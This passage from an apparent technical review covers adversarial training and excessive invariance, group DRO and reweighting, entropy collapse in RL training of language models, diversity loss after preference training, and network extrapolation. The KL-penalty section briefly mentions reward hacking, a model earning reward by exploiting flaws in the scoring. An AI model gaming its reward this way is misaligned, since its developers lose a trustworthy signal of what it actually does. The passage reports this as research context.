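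These results come from a few dozen very simple images, and the gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. In Jacobsen's earlier version of the experiment, the ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel alterations, slightly less than the best robust model, and on none of the alterations limited to 0.3.

Standard tests miss this fault because MNIST's digits are clean and centred, and none resemble the altered images. A network can therefore rely on crude features that survive large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, though it is unreliable for 8s in general. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but the networks trained with large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

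*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training a network on invariance-based and perturbation-based adversarial examples at the same time can make it relatively robust to both. This training requires correct labels for the altered images. The researchers used human labels because the earlier automatic method had mislabeled some images.

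### Photographs and larger models

Attacks within the standard radius already change what some photographs show. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photos and 73.7% of attacked ones. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked photos that had fooled it. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the class given by the original label. In 39% of those, the model gave the same answer as most of the human raters, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

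A radius of 8/255 is therefore too large for at least 7% of the 10,000 test photos, if the judgments of three raters from the research team are reliable. Preliminary results from the same experiments suggest that attacks during training also create such images. If so, the training rewards excessive invariance.

It is harder to tell whether large robust models have more of this fault than ordinary ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find pictures that two robust classifiers put into different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. None of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people clearly more often than the others. Each agreed about half the time, and their average had to be 50% because each person's answer matched exactly one classifier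 in the pair.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Neither a model's size nor its measured robustness predicted its agreement with people. But the pictures lay outside the training radius and the researchers tested no ordinary classifier, so adversarial training may not have caused the disagreement.

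Some evidence points the other way. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a network confidently assigned to a class. They estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, and many of the images it confidently classified as cats looked like noise. The estimate for the most robust of 18 networks was about 250, compared with about 10 for real photos of a class. The search required 90% confidence, well above a robust network's typical confidence on real photos, so part of the difference between the networks may reflect the robust network's lower confidence. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that people could recognise more of the images that a robust network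 treated as equivalent than of those that an ordinary network treated as equivalent.

Both sets of results could be right, because they concern different kinds of excessive invariance. Close to a training photo, adversarial training can make a network keep a label past the point where people would change their answer. Far from any photo, ordinary networks confidently label images that mean nothing to people, and adversarial training seems to reduce this.

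Raising the perturbation radius for every image gains little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, switching to a radius of 10/255 partway through training cut final accuracy on unperturbed images from 82.1% to 78.8%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a shift towards penalties that vary by example. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) train with radii up to 16/255 while trying to match the network's answers to what people would see.

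Training could use a separate perturbation radius for each image, small enough that changes within it preserve the image's label. This would stop training from assigning false labels to perturbed images, but the network would still be sensitive to harmless changes beyond the radius, and setting the radius requires knowing where people's answers change. Researchers mostly judge these methods by accuracy with and without attack. Neither measure detects excessive invariance, where a network keeps its answer even though the correct label has changed, so it remains unclear whether adaptive penalties reduce it.

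### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group methods change how much existing examples count in training, without adding new inputs. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds cut from photos onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds are on water and most of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a classifier can do well on average by using only the background. Such a classifier has excessive invariance, because its answer doesn't change when a waterbird replaces a landbird on the same background.

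Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It divides the data into groups, such as "waterbird on land", and replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over weights of: max over groups g of [ average loss on group g ]

Suppose 95% of the photos show a bird on its usual background and 5% show one on the other background. Two classifiers have these losses:

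| Classifier relies on | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 2.00 |
| Bird | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.40 |

The first classifier does better on ordinary training's objective, while the second does better on group DRO's. To train with group DRO, the program gives each group a weight. At each update, it multiplies that weight by exp(step size × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the two groups start with equal weights and the classifier relies on the background, one update with a step size of 1 raises the rare group's weight from 0.5 to 0.87. The program multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight, so the rare photos dominate training.

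Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with simple upweighting, which samples every group equally often. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction there, so models can rely on them too heavily. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

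| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO gave up 1 to 4 points of average accuracy and gained 11 to 41 points on the worst group.

These gains depended on stopping the network from memorising its training set. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss in any group for group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached only 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group.

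Strong weight decay had opposite effects under the two objectives. On Waterbirds, it cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training but raised it from 76.9% to 84.6% under group DRO. When the network could no longer memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, ordinary training gave up accuracy on them, while group DRO made the network learn features that also worked for them.

Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples doesn't apply here, because waterbirds on land look like waterbirds on water. Memorising the waterbirds on land individually only lets the network keep relying on the background.

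### How well simple rebalancing does

Simpler methods can provide much of the benefit of group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this left 224 of the 4,795 images, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. Across four datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for sampling the groups equally, 78.8% for discarding examples and 80.5% for group DRO. Without MultiNLI, one of the four datasets, discarding examples would be slightly ahead of group DRO.

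In these experiments, ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds' worst group, compared with the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Some of group DRO's apparent advantage therefore probably depends on how researchers tune the baseline. Every method needed group labels in the validation set, the held-out data that researchers use to choose settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points.

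Discarding most of the data helps because the network learns to rely on the background from the discarded images. The method would work poorly on data with many rare kinds of example and no group labels, because discarding examples at random would remove some of those kinds altogether.

### When the hard examples have wrong labels

Methods that put more weight on high losses give more weight to mislabelled examples as well as rare ones. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) flipped 20% of the labels in one of two large groups and left a small group clean. The noisy group always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained only on that group and not on the small one it was supposed to help.

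Methods that work without group labels can go wrong in the same way. "Just train twice" trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. According to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), when labels are noisy, this method mainly upweights mislabelled examples, and the second model memorises them.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured how wrong labels affect group DRO on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% when they flipped 10% of the training labels, and to 52.2%, close to guessing, at 30%. Their method still reached 85.3% with 30% flipped. It weights each training image by its similarity to a small, correctly labelled set from the rare groups, and ignores the loss. A landbird on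 land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it looks unlike the correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also used a trusted set to guide the weights, and found that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the other labels corrupted.

Wrong labels also explain why adversarial training and group reweighting affect excessive invariance differently. Group reweighting keeps each real example with its original label, so any wrong labels come from the data. If most labels are right, it reduces excessive invariance by making the network respond to the bird as well as the background. Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original. If the perturbation radius is large enough to include images whose true class has changed, some of these labels are wrong even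 when the original data is labeled perfectly, and the network learns to ignore the change. Neither kind of error can be detected from the loss alone, which is why the most successful remedies depend on people's labels for altered digits or on a small set of trusted examples.

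## Reinforcement learning and the loss of unlikely outputs

Adversarial training and group reweighting both need a correct label for every training example. Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a program that scores the model's own outputs, and training makes low-scoring outputs less likely. This could make the model more rigid by narrowing the range of outputs it produces.

### Learning from checked answers

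Developers often train language models on maths and coding problems with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check the answer. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, picking each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
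3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Tokens in the right answers get an advantage of 1.73, and tokens in the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The check covers only the final result, so a sensible step in a wrong answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

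Training multiplies the ordinary logit gradient by the advantage, A. The logit of a chosen token with probability p therefore gets a push of A(1 − p), and the other logits share an equal and opposite push in proportion to their probabilities. The sizes of all the pushes add up to 2|A|(1 − p), which is 0.2|A| for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.9|A| for one with probability 0.05. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions about the layers, the gradient reaching every layer of the network also lies between two multiples of 1 − p.

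*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% the size of the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produced one only 50% of its size. The first figure probably exceeds 100% because the researchers averaged each group's gradient over only that group's tokens, whereas the full gradient also averages in many likely tokens that contribute almost nothing.

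A strong push each time a token appears doesn't keep the token in use, because an unlikely token seldom appears. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model either writes "wait" and checks its work, with probability p, or carries on. If the advantage is simply the reward minus its average, the average push on the logit for "wait" is:

p(1 − p) × (success rate after "wait" − success rate after carrying on)

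If checking succeeds less often early in training, "wait" becomes rarer. If the model later gets better at checking, training starts to raise the probability of "wait", but the push is about 95 times weaker at a probability of 0.0005 than it would have been at 0.05.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much an output's starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model learned quickly if they had first fine-tuned it to make the quotation more likely. If they had fine-tuned it to make the quotation almost impossible, it never learned, because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. They also found that models could learn such behaviour if the reward gave partial credit for near misses. An output that training has driven out may therefore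 be hard to recover with pass-or-fail rewards even though the network can still learn it from richer feedback. In that case, training would have narrowed the network's outputs without reducing its plasticity.

### Policy entropy and its collapse

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next action, here a token. Policy entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

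H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is the average surprise, in bits, of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. It is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. Developers usually report the average over all positions in the model's answers, sometimes using natural logarithms instead of base 2.

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this average towards zero. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model samples fewer alternatives, and fewer of them can be rewarded. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises a study of eleven models by Cui and colleagues, in which entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training. By then the models had made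 76% of their eventual gain. Performance R followed the curve R = −a·e^H + b, where H is entropy and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, performance stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero, since e^0 is 1. The fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned to solve the problems will also be more certain.

Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which tokens it moves. To a first approximation:

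change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability of each token, change in its logit)

Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely or lowers the probability of unlikely ones, and it rises in the opposite cases. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* argues that penalties on wrong answers promote exploration by spreading probability over the alternatives. That holds if the penalised token was the most likely one. But if the penalised token had a probability of 0.05 and the most likely token has 0.9, the most likely token's logit gets nearly all of the upward push, so the penalty lowers entropy.

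In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared successive saved versions of their models and found that the formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations. Its researchers suspect that their calculation failed because it assumed plain gradient descent, while they trained with a different optimiser.

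*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports that a small fraction of tokens dominates the covariance. Restraining those tokens can help. In the *Recipe* documentation page for verl, an open-source training library, Cui and colleagues report average gains over GRPO from doing so of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

### What the KL penalty and clipping limit

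Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Clay and colleagues say the penalty is meant to preserve fluency and prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

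The penalty only weakly preserves unlikely outputs. Suppose the reference model gives "wait" a probability of 0.05, and the trained model drops the word completely while keeping the other tokens in proportion. The penalty is only −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits. It is averaged over the outputs that the trained model produces, so an output the model never produces adds nothing. With the two distributions swapped, KL(reference ‖ policy) would be 0.4 bits if the probability of "wait" had fallen to 1 in 10,000 and 0.7 bits at 1 in a million, and it would grow without limit as the probability approached zero.

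Clipping has a different purpose. Generating answers is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. As the model changes, the batch represents its behaviour less and less well. For each token, the training program therefore computes a ratio:

ratio = the token's probability now / its probability when the model wrote the answer

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, whereas one that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts the growth of unlikely tokens most within each batch, though they can keep rising over many batches. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that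 the gradient grew to about 200 times its normal size without any clipping.

DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, raises only the upper limit on the probability ratio, typically to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain more. *STARE* (2026) points out that this has little effect when developers take one step per batch, because the ratio then stays close to 1. It adds that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities when it writes, only delays entropy collapse.

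### Should unlikely tokens count for less?

Yang and colleagues think that unlikely tokens have too much influence on training. In one test, training only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those likely tokens directly did. Ordinary GRPO training should raise the probabilities of tokens in successful answers, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens, because the updates from unlikely tokens outweighed their own.

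One remedy multiplies each token's advantage by αp + 1 − α, where p is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps about 70% of its advantage, and one with a probability near 1 keeps almost all of it. Another remedy updates the unlikely tokens before the likely ones, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the first method improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains on maths tests were much smaller. With one training set, for example, reweighting the advantages raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 40.0%.

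*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The team used a filter called top-p to stop a model from choosing its least likely tokens while it wrote training answers. With top-p at 0.95, the model chooses only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Even this mild filter substantially reduced the accuracy the model reached through training, and stricter filters reduced it further.

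The team then gave unlikely tokens more weight by multiplying each advantage by 1 + α(1 − p), and compared this with Yang and colleagues' reweighting. The table shows averages over three maths tests for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Average accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| DAPO, less weight on unlikely tokens | 43.1% | 53.6% |
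| DAPO, more weight on unlikely tokens | 43.8% | 62.3% |

Both kinds of reweighting slightly improved single-attempt results, but giving unlikely tokens less weight reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the method from Yang and colleagues, which was unstable at DAPO's usual upper clipping limit and so ran with a lower one. The Qwen Pilot Team attribute the weaker 16-attempt result to the lower entropy that this limit produced.

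### Protecting words such as "wait"

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied which unlikely tokens disappear during training. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often start a new line of reasoning. When the model samples them at low probability, they appear far more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so training repeatedly penalizes them. GRPO removed these low-probability uses but kept the words themselves. "Wait" remained mostly in places where the model already gave it a high probability and where it no longer introduced an alternative.

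The standard remedy for low entropy is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. The bonus made performance collapse faster. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best average score over five maths tests was 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the best average was 50.4% with the bonus and 57.4% without it.

The entropy bonus rewards spread-out probabilities whether or not the tokens make sense. If a model that assigned all its probability to one next token moves 1% of it to "wait", entropy rises by 0.08 bits. If it spreads the same 1% evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens, entropy rises by 0.21 bits. Huang and colleagues found that the bonus made irrelevant words, such as "cost" and "fine", appear more often in the middle of mathematical arguments.

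Their own method, Lp-Reg, tries to protect useful unlikely tokens without encouraging the irrelevant ones. It starts with a filter, which discards every token whose probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's. The remaining probabilities are then scaled up to total 1. For example:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.80 | 0.808 |
| "then" | 0.16 | 0.162 |
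| "wait" | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| "cost" | 0.01 | 0 |

The threshold here is 2% of 0.80, or 0.016, so the filter keeps "wait" and removes "cost". The filter relies on the observation that, throughout training, words like "wait" had a higher average probability than irrelevant words, though the two groups' probabilities overlapped.

Lp-Reg then adds a penalty for a token in a training answer only if three conditions hold:

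- The token's probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch, or the lowest 0.5% for the larger model.
- The token survived the filter.
- The token's advantage is negative, so ordinary training would make it less likely.

Lp-Reg's penalty is the forward divergence, KL(filtered distribution ‖ policy). It grows steeply as the probability of a token that passed the filter approaches zero, whereas the usual KL penalty barely changes. The filtered distribution comes from the model and changes with it, so Lp-Reg can slow a useful token's decline but doesn't guarantee it a minimum probability, and a token that falls below the filter's threshold loses its protection.

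Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on the 14-billion-parameter model, 2.66 points above the next-best method. This gain is modest, and each score is the method's best at any point in training, which can overstate the performance of a noisy run. Lp-Reg did not beat every rival when the researchers took several gradient steps per batch. In a separate run, the 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps.

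Experiments that changed parts of the method give better evidence for the explanation. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the filter, and it did not improve when they protected the positions with the highest entropy instead of the least likely tokens. Those positions included many formatting marks and routine terms such as "sqrt", where the model was unsure of the next token but the choice made little difference. The method still worked when they also protected tokens in successful answers, but learning was slower. Reversing the divergence made results worse.

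### Deletion, reweighting and protection

The three results are mostly compatible because the researchers treated unlikely tokens differently. The top-p filter removes them from the training answers, so they can never be rewarded. Yang and colleagues keep them but shrink their updates. With α = 0.3, an unlikely token in a failed answer still becomes less likely, but about 30% more slowly, so this reweighting can help preserve it. Lp-Reg counteracts only the updates that make tokens less likely, and only for tokens that pass its filter.

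Researchers still disagree about whether unlikely tokens should have more weight or less. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* suggests that the answer depends partly on how many gradient steps developers take on each batch. It addresses a similar conflict between the work of Yang and colleagues and a method that trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that this method preserves or improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues took 2 steps per batch, while the other method took 16. The ratio used for clipping varies most for unlikely tokens, so after many steps clipping has already removed much of their gradient, and reducing their weight further does more harm than good.

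Experiments in the same work partly support this. On maths, the combined methods of Yang and colleagues scored 33.4% with 2 steps per batch and 26.5% with 16, a larger drop than DAPO's, from 38.7% to 36.0%. But they scored lower than DAPO even with 2 steps. On questions about tables, they scored slightly higher than DAPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, 68.9% against 68.4%. The number of steps therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the best weighting probably also depends on the task and the rest of the training recipe.

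### Less variety after preference training

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers use preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of responses and the language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

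Both methods normally limit movement away from a reference model, yet even an ideal solution can be much narrower than people's preferences. The policy that maximises reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference) is:

final probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a poem in rhyme or in free verse, and 60% of raters prefer rhyme. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, so the model ends up writing 98% of its poems in rhyme. Training has almost eliminated free verse, even though 40% of raters preferred it. With β = 1, the model would write 60% of its poems in rhyme, but it would also follow the raters' preferences less closely on everything else.

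Earlier studies found that RLHF and DPO reduce output diversity, and Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of training can amplify dominant preferences, according to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that diversity dropped most steeply at the DPO stage. Raising the sampling temperature after training does not restore the lost diversity.

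Some of that variety was worthless. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also cites Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that the high-quality outputs of preference-trained models were more diverse than those of other models. An untrained model might write ten different stories, three of them good, while a trained one writes six different stories, all good. Total variety has fallen, but a reader has more good stories to choose from. Only the loss of useful responses counts as narrowing, so raw diversity scores can exaggerate the problem.

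Developers can also change the preference data. They can select diverse responses as the preferred ones, or allow ties so that the model isn't trained to favor one of two equally good responses.

### One attempt or many

Whether narrowing hurts performance depends largely on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before training, and afterward solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both at least once before training, and now it solves only one.

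Real models show a weaker version of this pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their original versions on a single attempt but worse when both had many attempts. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six methods. On a standard maths test, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 36.0% to between 68.6% and 77.2%. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts was 94.8% before training and between 89.6% and 94.8% afterwards, excluding one method whose training later broke down.

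Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost solution strategies or only different ways of writing the same one. They grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the groups, calculated with natural logarithms. Two equally common strategies give a value of 2, and a 90% to 10% split gives 1.38. Every trained model lost some of this effective number, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9%. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts, but this finding is based on one training run per method and only five or six methods at each model size.

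Overall entropy predicted accuracy poorly. One method reduced entropy to nearly zero early in training and still reached 71.0% accuracy on single attempts with the larger model. Failed answers generally had higher entropy than successful ones, so some of the lost entropy was uncertainty that led to mistakes.

Narrowing can also limit later training. When a model's eight answers to a problem are nearly identical, they usually all pass or all fail, so every advantage is zero. *STARE* describes how this eventually leaves no useful steps to take. A developer who sees progress stop might suspect loss of plasticity, but the network may be getting no signal. Harder problems, partial credit or examples written by another model could supply that signal. If the network then learned normally, its plasticity would be intact.

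The Qwen Pilot Team's results suggest that developers don't always have to give up variety for accuracy, since giving unlikely tokens more weight improved on DAPO's results with both one attempt and 16 attempts. Losing variety usually does little harm when a user wants one correct answer. It does more harm when a program can check many attempts and keep the best, or when the user wants a range of ideas. Calibration can suffer even if variety is preserved, since a model may try several approaches and be overconfident in each.

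## What a trained model outputs on unfamiliar inputs

Training directly shapes a model's outputs only on inputs like those in its training data. On other inputs, the output is a side effect of the model's architecture and what it learned from the training data. According to a 2018 proof, common classifiers make predictions with near-total confidence far from the training data, but in 2023 experiments on eight datasets, networks' predictions moved towards a cautious average guess.

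### Near-certainty far from the data

Suppose a very simple classifier separates cats from dogs by weight alone. It computes a score, which is the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat":

score = 0.5 × weight in kilograms − 4

The probability of "dog" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An animal of 8 kg scores 0 and gets a probability of 50%. At 10 kg the probability is 73%, and at 20 kg it is 99.8%. A horse of 500 kg scores 246, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of almost 1 and "cat" a probability of about 1 in 10^107. The score keeps rising linearly with weight, even though the training data contained no animals of that size.

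Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that large networks behave in the same way if they consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a straight-line function of the input, like the score above.
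2. Take an input and multiply all its values by an ever larger factor. The regions are convex, so this path can't leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit, the leader's margin grows without limit.
4. The softmax function turns this growing margin into a probability that approaches 1.

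The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that a trained network is very likely to meet. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to lower confidence, but the network still becomes highly confident farther from the training data. Other architectures can avoid this. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a particular training example, so far from all of them the network gives every class nearly the same probability.

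Hein and colleagues also multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photos. The resulting pixel values were too large for a valid image, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs because their pixel values are limited. When the researchers forced the values back into the normal range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

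Networks that predict a number can go wrong in a similar way. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU network trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. A straight continuation is correct if the true relationship is also straight beyond the data. For example, a ReLU network trained on y = |x|, with the corner at zero inside the training range, extrapolates almost perfectly.

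A network's output outside the training range also depends on its components. In the same work, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off there. Networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, grew without limit on both sides in 14 of 15 training runs. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, can prevent such growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within fixed limits, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Small networks behaved similarly in their experiments.

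An output within fixed limits can still be wrong or depend on chance. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes 100 small networks, trained with different random seeds, whose predictions varied in a region without training data.

### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of networks that take images or text as input usually move towards a constant as the input becomes less like the training data. This constant is close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier trained on 60% cats and 40% dogs, this output is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average of the training targets.

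The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a second, simpler classifier to tell the set apart from the training data. Their measure was the average probability that this classifier gave to the correct source, which ranged from 0.5, for indistinguishable sets, to 1. On all eight datasets, more distinguishable inputs tended to produce outputs closer to the best constant guess. The test inputs included corrupted photos, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers. The reviews are weaker evidence because the researchers kept only reviews the network had misclassified.

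Some of the networks predicted both a value and a margin of error. On unfamiliar inputs, the margin widened towards that of the best constant guess, so the drift was not simply all outputs shrinking to zero.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a weakening of the signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. Training makes the weights respond strongly in the few directions that matter for the training data and weakly in the others. Suppose a layer doubles any signal in direction A and cuts any signal in direction B to a fifth. A familiar photo produces a signal of (1, 0), all in direction A, which leaves the layer with strength 2. An unfamiliar photo produces an equally strong signal of (0.3, 0.95), which leaves as (0.6, 0.19), with strength 0.63. If the same relative weakening happened in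 three layers in a row, the unfamiliar photo's signal would be about 3% as strong as the familiar one's.

With so little signal left, the biases determine most of the output. The researchers calculated what a network would output if no signal reached one of its last layers, and found it was close to the best constant guess. They also analysed a simplified network with one bias at the end, which training sets according to the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If those labels have the same mix as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant guess.

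The drift did not always occur. When the researchers altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the signal inside the network grew stronger and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. Another network, which estimated people's ages from photos, drifted toward the constant guess when the photos were blurred. But when speckled noise was added, its signal grew stronger and it predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

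### Which way the input leaves the data

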